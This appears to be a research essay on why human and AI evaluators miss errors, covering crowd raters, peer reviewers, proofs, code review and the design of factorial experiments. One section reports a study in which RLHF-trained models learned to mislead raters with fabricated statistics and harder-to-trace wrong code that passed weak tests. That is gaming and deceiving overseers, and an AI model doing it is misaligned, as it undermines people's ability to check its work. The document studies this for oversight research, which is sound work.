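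In Cecil and Freedman's more recent medical study, the first raters were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers. New reviewers examined 834 sections, and in nearly all of them the raters had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. By the reviewers' verdicts, an individual rater had found only about 20% of the errors.

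That share is uncertain. The reviewers saw comments from the raters and GPT-5, and in 8% of the medical experts' judgements these comments changed "no error" to "error". Some of the comments concerned missing information or false citations, which the raters' instructions had not asked them to look for. Both factors make raters look worse. But errors that neither the raters nor GPT-5 noticed don't count as misses, which makes raters look better.

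The medical professionals found a smaller share of the errors than the students and AI researchers did. Cecil and Freedman had asked only the other two groups to find at least one source. Looking things up may therefore have helped more than medical training, although the groups could have differed in other ways.

The reviewers' first impressions give some idea of the causes. Before reading any comments, the medical experts among them reported an error in 65% of their judgements and said they needed to do research in only 12%. The professional fact-checkers reported an error in 47% and needed research in 35%. A doctor looking at a single section could recognize most of these errors from memory, which suggests that many of the medical professionals' misses were attention misses. The same errors could easily be knowledge misses for an AI researcher. This evidence is indirect, because the reviewers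 were not the doctors who had missed the errors.

Raters of other medical answers seem to miss errors too. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on an existing dataset and gave medical experts the sections in which GPT-5 had found an error but the original annotators had not. The experts confirmed an error in 78% of these sections, though some of the errors were minor or arguably outside what the original annotators had been asked to judge.

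### Tone, length and references

A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues told several models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The same was true of inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresents something in the request, such as an article to be summarized.

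A rater who lacks the facts may judge an answer by its tone instead. If the answer sounds confident, a rater may also skip checks they could have made. The crowdworkers had the original text in front of them, so missing outside facts can't explain the inconsistencies they overlooked. Tone did not significantly change how often they reported that an answer contradicted itself.

Tone may also affect false alarms. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normally worded ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. A bad general impression seems to have a similar effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that had been written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

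In *Plausibility as Failure*, three members of the research team rated answers by four chatbots over three rounds, and two colleagues analyzed their scores and comments. The raters tended to reward long answers with many references, even if the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also had trouble noticing contradictions. For example, Gemini correctly answered that the UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes in the field anyway, and none of the three raters objected.

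The analysts concluded that raters often skimmed the answers and matched keywords. But they inferred this from the raters' scores and comments, without watching anyone read. A rater who read every word but had forgotten the beginning by the end would have given the same scores and comments.

Long texts can cause false alarms too. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions they came from and marked any errors. In a sample that experts checked, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in the description marked it as wrong. Many crowdworkers may also have been careless, since only 24% passed the attention checks.

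### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers from before and after RLHF to test whether the training makes errors harder to catch.

In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) and a question with two possible answers. They also saw which answer the model chose and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the code.

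Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
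| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of answers raters were likely to approve, the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often.

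The time limit makes the reading results hard to generalize. To finish the passage in three minutes, a rater would have to read about 1,300 words a minute, several times the normal speed. Most raters must therefore have searched the passage or relied on the argument. The percentages are also out of date, because the models were small and from 2023.

The programming reward came from passing the two simplest tests for the problem, not directly from raters. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The result therefore shows what a model can learn when evaluators rely on easy tests.

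Some of the changes in the arguments took advantage of what raters didn't know. One question was about open access, the practice of making research free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that open access would give publishers more money, and quoted statistics about billions in gains for national economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A rater agreed with the answer because of the statistics, apparently without checking them against the passage. The argument also has a gap that raters could see without the passage, since a gain for the economy doesn't mean more money for publishers. A rater who had spelled out the step from one to the other might have rejected the answer even while believing the statistics.

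Training also removed errors that raters could easily see. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

After training, the programs were harder to trace because they had fewer helper functions (small functions for one part of the job) and more complicated loops and conditions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own three to five tests, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, raters could easily find the error in the version from before training because it was in a short function called `check`. The trained model's version had no helper functions and passed every test the raters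 wrote, but it passed only 27% of the official tests, while the earlier version passed 58%.

As a shortcut, raters also looked first for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, for example by reading beyond the end of a list. The trained model made fewer such errors, so the shortcut helped less.

These explanations come from reading the outputs and the raters' comments. Nobody gave raters the same faulty programs in a more readable form, so we can't tell how many of the extra misses happened because the code was hard to trace and how many because the tests were too easy.

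### Research reports written by AI

Research reports written by AI models can contain hundreds of claims, and errors are common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy.

Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists can find such errors. They recruited PhD students who had published in their fields and had AI systems write reports on the students' own questions. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers picked 40 claims per report, favouring important claims and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. They hid claims with known answers among these, and students had to do well on the hidden claims to receive full pay.

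The researchers had seeded 120 of the 143 hidden claims with an error, such as a citation to the wrong source, a reversal of cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The other 23 were true. Despite reporting high confidence, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly and got 56 wrong. At most 23 of those mistakes can be false alarms, so the students missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, or 28% to 47%.

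A pilot study suggests that annotators made mistakes both because they lacked knowledge and because their attention faded. A specialist in one area of language model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring area. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session went on. Huang and colleagues give no counts for either effect. The students in the main study worked within their own specialities, which should have reduced the lack of knowledge but not the loss of attention.

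The students then reconsidered their verdicts with help from an AI model that had checked the same claims and explained its conclusions. In the first round, the model was right about 40 of the 56 hidden claims that the students had got wrong, and the students corrected 32 of those 40 verdicts. In the 23 cases where the model was wrong and the students had been right, they switched to the wrong verdict only 4 times. After two more rounds with stronger models, they were right about 90.9% of the hidden claims.

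As with critiques of code, the corrections don't show what the students had lacked. The procedure also depended on the student and the model disagreeing. In the first round, both were wrong about 16 of the hidden claims, and the students corrected none of them.

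## What do expert reviewers miss in scientific papers and proofs?

Peer reviewers get a whole manuscript and have to decide what to doubt, unlike the PhD students in Huang and colleagues' study, who judged a list of claims from AI research reports one by one. Journals and conferences choose reviewers for their knowledge of the field, which most crowd raters lack, so reviewers' misses help show what people overlook when they know more about the subject.

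### Errors planted in medical papers

In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to an editorial in the BMJ, the 221 who responded spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

Some reviewers may have seen more errors than they reported. One later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted fuller comments. By the trial's count, this reviewer missed at least five of the eight errors, but they had deliberately stopped looking.

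In a larger experiment, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about a third at best.

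The reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment. If doctors can influence the choice, healthier patients may end up in the treatment group and make the treatment look better than it is. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Noticing the error may have led the first group to reject the paper, so the gap doesn't show that stricter reviewers read more carefully. People who review trials for a medical journal presumably know why randomization matters, so inattention probably explains many of these misses.

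Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect errors, especially errors about a study's context. If "context" means how a study relates to earlier research, a reviewer needs to know that research, and even an expert could miss such an error because they don't know a relevant fact.

Training had only a slight effect. According to ASAPbio's summary of the same trial, both trained groups found more major errors than the control group soon after the training, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Reviewers may have forgotten the training, or it may have temporarily reminded them to check things they already knew about. Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. It found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist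 probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results.

### Arithmetic that readers could have checked

Errors planted for an experiment may differ from the ones researchers make on their own. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published heart study with 39 natural discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The heart study had passed peer review and, after criticism, a second statistical review.

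Many of the discrepancies took only simple arithmetic to find. In one table, 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain condition, but each patient is 0.5% of the total, so the share could be 18.0% or 18.5% but not 18.1%. Another table listed a change of −29.3 for a measurement that fell from 1546 to 1539, which is a change of −7.

Cole and colleagues told 260 readers to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

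Half of the readers were medical students, but the median among the others was also zero. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time of 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Missing knowledge can't explain much of this. Cole and colleagues had excluded one problem because spotting it required knowing a particular statistics program.

People who are told to look for errors don't always do so. When asked afterwards what they had been doing, many readers said they had compared the two groups of patients or considered what the results meant. Only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. An experimenter who attributes every miss to missing knowledge or failed tracing would therefore be wrong about many of these readers.

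Reviewers, even beginners, can do better when given a narrower task with specific questions. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. After online training, each used a detailed checklist to assess one manuscript. They looked for missing information and for a switched primary outcome, meaning that the paper's main outcome is not the one the researchers had registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared both these assessments and the combined reports of the journals' reviewers with the verdicts of experienced systematic reviewers.

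| | Beginners with the checklist | Journals' own reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete sections caught | 86% | 20% |
| Complete sections wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes caught | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

A reviewer can catch a switched outcome by comparing the paper with its entry in a public registry. The journals' reviewers could have done this, so most of them probably never opened the registry. The result for incomplete sections is less clear, because the checklist explained what a complete description contains as well as telling reviewers where to look. The journals' reviewers may also have noticed some gaps and thought them too small to mention. The beginners also raised many more false alarms.

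### Criticisms that only AI reviewers raised

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' official reviewers and from three AI models of late 2025, which could also read the supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported.

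About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (margin of error 16% to 35%) appeared in no human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, and 48% as correct, highly significant and well supported. So roughly one in eight of all the AI reviewers' criticisms was a sound and important point that no human reviewer had raised.

The human reviewers also seldom repeated each other's points, so missing these problems doesn't mean they were unable to see them. In Kim and colleagues' data, 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. An expert thus leaves out about three quarters of what a given colleague raises, but probably could have understood most of it. When Kim and colleagues paired every criticism by one human reviewer with every criticism by another, only 3.4% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. That figure understates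 the overlap, because two reviewers with nine criticisms each produce 81 pairs, and only 9 of those (11%) would match even if their lists were identical.

The scientists' comments give some idea of why people had not raised certain points. Of these comments, 132 praised a strength of the AI reviewers, and the table lists the four most common kinds of strength. The last column is an inference from the descriptions.

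| What the scientists praised | Comments | Why a person might not have raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of statistics and methods | 45 | Didn't know the requirement, or didn't check it |
| Reading the submitted code | 28 | Never opened the code |
| Technical depth in a specialty | 27 | Lacked a fact |
| Spotting mismatches between sections | 15 | Didn't compare them, or had forgotten one of them |

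These comments are about the AI reviewers' strengths in general, so the counts don't show how many of the criticisms that no human reviewer made are due to each cause.

Code is the clearest example of material that reviewers skip. One paper used a neural network to describe the electrons in a solid. Its main formula multiplied two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but its algorithm multiplied two identical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 pointed out the mismatch and used the submitted code to show that the difference mattered. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". Half of the papers came with at least 18 code files. A reviewer who chooses to skip them knows that they could contain errors, so a reminder would help only if it came with more time. In this example, though,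 the reviewer could have found the mismatch without reading the code, by comparing the formula with the algorithm.

The AI reviewers also lacked knowledge and had trouble with long material, which mostly led to false alarms. The most common complaint about them, in 54 of 260 critical comments, was that they didn't know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper left out some of what an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that such information stays inside CERN, the physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it.

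Another 37 comments concerned information that an AI reviewer had called missing although the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models summarizing text that is too long to process at once, which can lose details. A person who forgets an earlier part of a long paper might make the same mistake.

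The AI reviewers also left out many of the human reviewers' criticisms. Together, the three models covered 46% of them, and 59% of those that the scientists rated highest on all counts. Each model could list only five points per paper, so the models, like the human reviewers, may have found problems that they didn't report.

### References to papers that do not exist

Experts miss some errors that take no expertise to detect. GPTZero, which makes a tool for finding invented citations, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and listed 100 confirmed cases in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which draws on GPTZero's analysis, counts at least 53 such papers, about 1% of those accepted.

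Other fields of computing and science have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked the references in 17,842 papers from language processing conferences and workshops against a database, then searched by hand for those without a match. About 300 papers contained a reference that nobody could find. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references across several large collections of papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Checks by preprint servers and journals had caught only a fraction of these.

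Missing one of these references is usually an attention miss by the definition used here, because a reviewer who looked it up would have found that it didn't exist. But a paper may have 60 references, and an invented one can have a plausible title and the names of real researchers, so reviewers have reasons not to look. According to Fortune (2026), NeurIPS suggested that some authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference. A reviewer who recognizes the real paper has little reason to check the details.

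Looking up a sample of references is more likely to expose fabrication when a paper contains many invented ones. If 2 of a paper's 60 references are invented, close to GPTZero's average, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has a 31% chance of finding at least one. If seven are invented, the chance is 74%. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about AI, and they were concentrated in a few papers. One paper contained seven and another four, while 46 had none. Automatic checks can also fail. An earlier version of the same audit extracted no references from 16 papers, including three of the four with fabrications.

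None of these counts shows how often reviewers miss invented references, because the published papers no longer contain the ones reviewers caught, and authors can add references after review. Fortune reports stronger evidence from another AI conference, ICLR, where GPTZero found 50 invented references in papers that were still under review and that reviewers had already read. ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check submissions.

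### Gaps in published proofs

Checking a proof takes far more work than checking a reference, because a single bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it. An extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts the proof at 15,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take one person more than two years.

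A computer program can check a proof if people or AI agents first translate it into a formal language. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps.

Formal checking can also expose a gap in a short and famous argument. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem concerns two people who begin with the same beliefs and then learn different things. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. In *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune story reposted by QOSHE, the economist Scott Kominers describes how the formal checking system of a company called Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times. When he called colleagues, they first responded that it made sense and that "Aumann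 knows this".

Aumann's proof was missing a step, because the paper never proved an assumption the proof relied on. The paper is only four pages long, so length can't explain why readers overlooked the gap. They didn't need a new fact to notice it, although they might have needed one to fill it. They had to ask where the proof of the assumption was, and trust in a famous author may have kept them from asking. Some readers may also have noticed the gap and considered it easy to fill.

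Translating a proof into a form a computer can check can expose an error before the computer checks anything. Wheeler (2024) quotes New Scientist's account of how the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while translating material for a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians quickly fixed it, which suggests they already had the knowledge they needed. But translation requires a person to read every line and write out every step, so we can't tell whether earlier readers had lost track of the argument or never examined that part of it.

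## Which experiments can tell a missing fact from a failed trace?

Translating a proof line by line gives its readers every missing step at once, and a good critique does much the same for code. To find out whether a reviewer lacked a fact or lost track of the logic, an experimenter has to supply one without the other. Suppose a program should wait 30 seconds after a failed request before it tries again, 60 seconds after a second failure, and so on. The code is spread over three files:

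```javascript
// config.js
const config = { wait: 30 };

// delay.js
function delay(failures) { return config.wait * failures; }

// client.js
setTimeout(retry, delay(failures));
```

`setTimeout` counts in milliseconds, so the program tries again almost immediately. A reviewer may miss this because they don't know the unit. A reviewer who does know it may still lose track of what `delay` returns if hundreds of other lines separate the three pieces.

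A two-by-two experiment randomly divides reviewers into four groups. The first group gets only the code and a description of what it should do. The second also gets the fact that `setTimeout` takes its delay in milliseconds. Instead of that fact, the third gets a written trace showing that after the first failure `delay(1)` returns 30, so the program calls `setTimeout(retry, 30)`. The fourth gets both the fact and the trace. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and effort, so any difference in catch rates that is too large to be chance comes from the added information.

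The trace should not end with "and waits 30 milliseconds", because that would supply the fact as well. Both aids also draw attention to `setTimeout`, so the fact should appear in a longer list of rules, and the trace should give the values passed to every library call in the program.

Reviewers who don't get an aid should get other text of the same length, such as a true but irrelevant fact or a trace of code that works. Otherwise the aided groups might do better only because the extra reading slowed them down. A fifth group could get only an instruction to check the library calls. If that group caught as many errors as the group given the fact, most of the misses that seemed to come from missing knowledge would really come from inattention.

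### What four catch rates can show

Suppose the experiment uses many different errors and produces these catch rates, which are invented:

| | No trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| No fact | 30% | 45% |
| Fact | 50% | 80% |

The fact alone adds 20 percentage points and the trace alone adds 15. If the gains simply added up, reviewers with both aids would catch 65% of the errors. They catch 80%, and the extra 15 points are the *interaction*:

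80 − 50 − 45 + 30 = 15

The two aids together add 50 points, but each aid's share depends on which comes first. The fact adds 20 points if it comes first and 35 (from 45% to 80%) if it comes second, an average of 27.5. The trace adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 22.5. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They divide the 50 points fairly, but they don't measure how many misses had each cause.

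To count causes, we have to consider what each reviewer would have done in the other three groups. Call one reviewer facing one error a case, and assume that an aid never makes anybody miss an error they would otherwise have caught. Let *e* be the percentage of cases in which the reviewer misses the error without help but would catch it with either aid. Then:

1. The fact alone rescues 20% of cases. The trace would also have rescued *e* of these, so 20 − *e* need the fact in particular.
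2. The trace alone rescues 15%, so 15 − *e* need the trace in particular.
3. Both aids together rescue 50%. Subtracting the cases that a single aid can rescue leaves 50 − (20 − *e*) − (15 − *e*) − *e* = 15 + *e*, which need both.

No percentage can be negative, so *e* lies between 0 and 15, and the cases that need both aids make up between 15% and 30% of the total. The two extremes look like this:

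| What the reviewer needs to catch the error | If *e* = 0 | If *e* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | 30% |
| The fact | 20% | 5% |
| The trace | 15% | 0% |
| Either one | 0% | 15% |
| Both | 15% | 30% |
| Something else | 20% | 20% |

In both columns, 20% of cases are knowledge misses and 15% are tracing misses by the definitions used here, but in the second column every tracing miss is also a knowledge miss. The four catch rates are the same in both columns, so the experiment can't show which column is right.

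The interaction is the percentage of misses that need both aids minus the percentage for which either aid alone would be enough. It can therefore be zero even when some misses need both aids, if the two groups are equally large.

Small experiments can't even establish that there is an interaction. With 200 reviews in each group, the standard error of the interaction is

√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 200] ≈ 0.066

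or 6.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2 to 28 points. With 50 reviews per group it would run from about −11 to 41. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take over 1,300 reviews per group. The average effect of the fact is easier to measure, because its interval is half as wide: about 21 to 34 points with 200 reviews per group.

These calculations treat every review as independent. If each person stays in one group and reviews ten pieces of code, a modest correlation of 0.1 between the same person's results widens the interval for the interaction to about −3 to 33 points, even with 200 reviews per group.

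### More catches or just more suspicion?

An aid can also raise the catch rate by making reviewers object to more code, correct or not, so the experiment needs items without errors. In the retry example, the correct version sets `wait` to 30,000, and checking it takes the same fact and the same kind of trace.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good code from bad from the readiness to object. It measures the ability with the sensitivity index

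d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of faulty items the reviewer objects to, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items they object to, and z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(30%) = −0.52 and z(10%) = −1.28. A reviewer who objects to good and bad code equally often has a d′ of zero. These rates are invented:

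| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| A hint that makes reviewers suspicious | 50% | 22% | 0.77 |
| A hint that helps them tell good code from bad | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

Both hints raise the hit rate by 20 points, but the first hardly changes d′ because it just makes reviewers object on less evidence.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found such a shift in AI models that check other models' work. In one task, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Five models each had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke one. The models could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The recommendation came with no explanation of how the assistant had chosen it, a short explanation, a detailed one, or a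 detailed one in which the assistant also claimed to have double-checked the requirement in question.

The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whichever account they saw. More detailed accounts made them reject more of the correct ones too. The most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the two strongest models barely changed.

The experiment also varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. Without the names, the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that the reviews could not be matched to restaurants. Adding the names greatly reduced the false alarms.

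This is a factorial experiment, but it can't show whether a trace helps evaluators catch errors, because the models already caught nearly all of them. The accounts also included arguments for the recommendation, whereas a neutral trace would only list the steps.

Hit rates this high also cause a problem because z(100%) is infinite. Chen and colleagues used a standard correction that adds half a hit to the count and one item to the total, so 57 hits out of 57 become 57.5 out of 58. They also checked whether the models rejected wrong recommendations for the right reason, and in 98% of those rejections the models named the broken requirement. An experiment on code review needs the same check, because a reviewer who objects to a variable name in a faulty function hasn't caught the bug.

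The form of a trace may matter to people as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants a model's reasoning in six formats, with an error planted in some of the examples. Participants raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples when the reasoning was a plain series of steps, and on 20.8% when it was split into smaller problems. In the post-study survey, they most often chose the format with smaller problems as the one that made errors easiest to locate.

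The percentages probably represent about 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, and may have worked out the answer before reaching the last one. A two-by-two experiment can avoid this by showing each person each piece of code only once.

### Has anybody run this experiment with people?

No published study appears to have randomly given human evaluators the relevant fact, a written trace, both or neither. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. Participants judged whether 20 claims were true, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. One group saw only the claims, a second also got ten passages from Wikipedia, a third got an explanation by ChatGPT, and a fourth got both. Each group had 16 people.

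People with no help were right 59% of the time, those with the passages 73%, and those with the explanation 74%. People with both were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the correct verdict and 43% when it didn't. The explanations were correct for 78% of the claims, so this group was right about 77% of the time overall. The interaction is about 77 − 73 − 74 + 59 = −11 points, with a margin of error of roughly the same size.

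A negative interaction would mean that the aids overlap. We would expect overlap here because ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages, so they contained facts as well as reasoning. The explanations also stated a verdict, which a neutral trace would not do. An aid could also do harm. When the explanation was wrong, people who had only the explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. The bounds derived above don't apply when an aid does harm.

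*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people checked AI-written sentences when shown different combinations of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing search results and quotations from websites raised this to 73.3%. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts did not do significantly better than people working alone. Everyone who saw the reasoning also saw the quotations, so the study did not test the trace without the facts.

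In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved at the task, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. An estimate of how many errors evaluators miss because they lack a fact can therefore go out of date as they learn.

Other studies vary only one of the two factors. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people different kinds of explanation, but everybody could open the underlying evidence, so no group lacked the facts. Ferdowsi and colleagues varied only the trace, by showing some programmers the values at each line. The display also changed how much time people spent reading code. In the task that used a data library, programmers with the display had the list of AI suggestions open for a median of 14% of the time, versus 30% for those without it.

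*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* lists an earlier code review experiment in which researchers told some of the 14 participants which class had triggered the changes to the other classes, which is a kind of tracing aid. The experiment measured how well participants understood the change, not how many errors they found.

### One hint after another

An experimenter can give one reviewer a series of hints, for example an instruction to look again, then the fact, then the trace. The hint after which the reviewer finds the error suggests what they lacked. This method can classify a single miss, whereas the two-by-two experiment gives only percentages for a whole group. Braz and colleagues used just one hint, a warning to reviewers about a vulnerability they had missed.

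The order of the hints affects the classification. In the invented example, reviewers without help miss 70 of every 100 errors. If hints worked just as well one after another as they do from the start, the results would be:

| Order of hints | Caught after the first | Caught after the second | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, then trace | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Trace, then fact | 15 | 35 | 20 |

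With the same reviewers and errors, the fact can look responsible for 20 catches or 35, depending on which hint comes first. If a reviewer catches the error only after the second hint, we can't tell whether they needed both hints or only the second. Giving half of the reviewers each order removes the bias in the averages, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity. It also doesn't narrow the bounds, because the table contains no information beyond the four catch rates.

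Each hint also gives the reviewer another chance to read the code and implies that they have missed something. To measure the effect of extra time, the experimenter can give a comparison group irrelevant hints at the same intervals. The experimenter should also give series of hints after some code without errors, or reviewers will learn that a hint always means there is a bug.

### Testing what reviewers know and remember

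A third approach is to test the reviewers without changing the review task. If reviewers who score badly on a knowledge test miss more errors, missing knowledge may be the reason. Similarly, a link between low memory scores and missed errors may point to failed tracing. Baum and colleagues used this approach to relate memory scores to the detection of delocalized defects. It avoids hints that reveal too much, but people who know more may also be more careful or experienced, which could explain why they miss fewer errors.

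One cause can look more important than another only because researchers measured it more reliably. Suppose knowledge and memory each have a true correlation of 0.4 with catching errors. Suppose also that reviewers' catch scores have a reliability of 0.5, because they are based on only a few errors. A reliability of 1 would mean no random error. If the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.8, its expected correlation with catch scores is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.25. If the memory test has a reliability of 0.3, its expected correlation is only 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15.

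The test should also cover the particular fact, unlike those in the API puzzle studies. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, a randomized experiment on medical diagnosis, relates errors to knowledge of specific diseases. It cites a review that attributed only about 3% of 100 diagnostic errors to missing knowledge, but notes that other researchers think such reviews have underestimated its role.

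A specific test is most useful when combined with random assignment. Suppose reviewers take a quiz on a few dozen library functions some weeks before the experiment, and a random half of them then get the fact about `setTimeout`. If missing knowledge causes the misses, the fact should help mainly those who got the `setTimeout` question wrong. If it helps the others just as much, it is working as a reminder, and many of the misses it prevents are attention misses.

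### What AI reviewers make possible

A person can review a piece of code for the first time only once, but four fresh copies of an AI model can each review it with no memory of what the others saw. If the model's verdicts are stable, researchers can observe directly whether catching a given error requires the fact, the trace, either one or both, and the bounds narrow to a single number. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, no verdict changed.

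*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used AI reviewers in this way, giving them each of 47 software design documents under four conditions. An AI agent had seeded each document with three defects visible in the text, three missing decisions, and three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in a separate conversation. Reviewers who hadn't seen the conversation should rarely catch those conflicts. If they caught many, the document must have contained clues to the requirements. An experiment with people could use a similar check to confirm that the group not told a fact doesn't have it.

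In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) compared bugs that take different amounts of knowledge to catch. In the first experiment, Claude reviewed five short functions with boundary bugs, such as a leap-year rule that mishandled century years. It reviewed each function five times and always caught the bug. In the second, the five bugs broke conventions of a particular field, such as how bond traders estimate an interest rate between two known ones. Claude caught three of these bugs in all five runs, one in four runs, and the interest-rate bug in none.

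The comments in the second set of functions originally stated the conventions, so Claude could simply compare the code with the comments. Zietsman noticed this and replaced them with neutral ones. The original comments in effect supplied the fact from the two-by-two design, but the paper gives no catch rates for the version with those comments, and nobody varied the trace.

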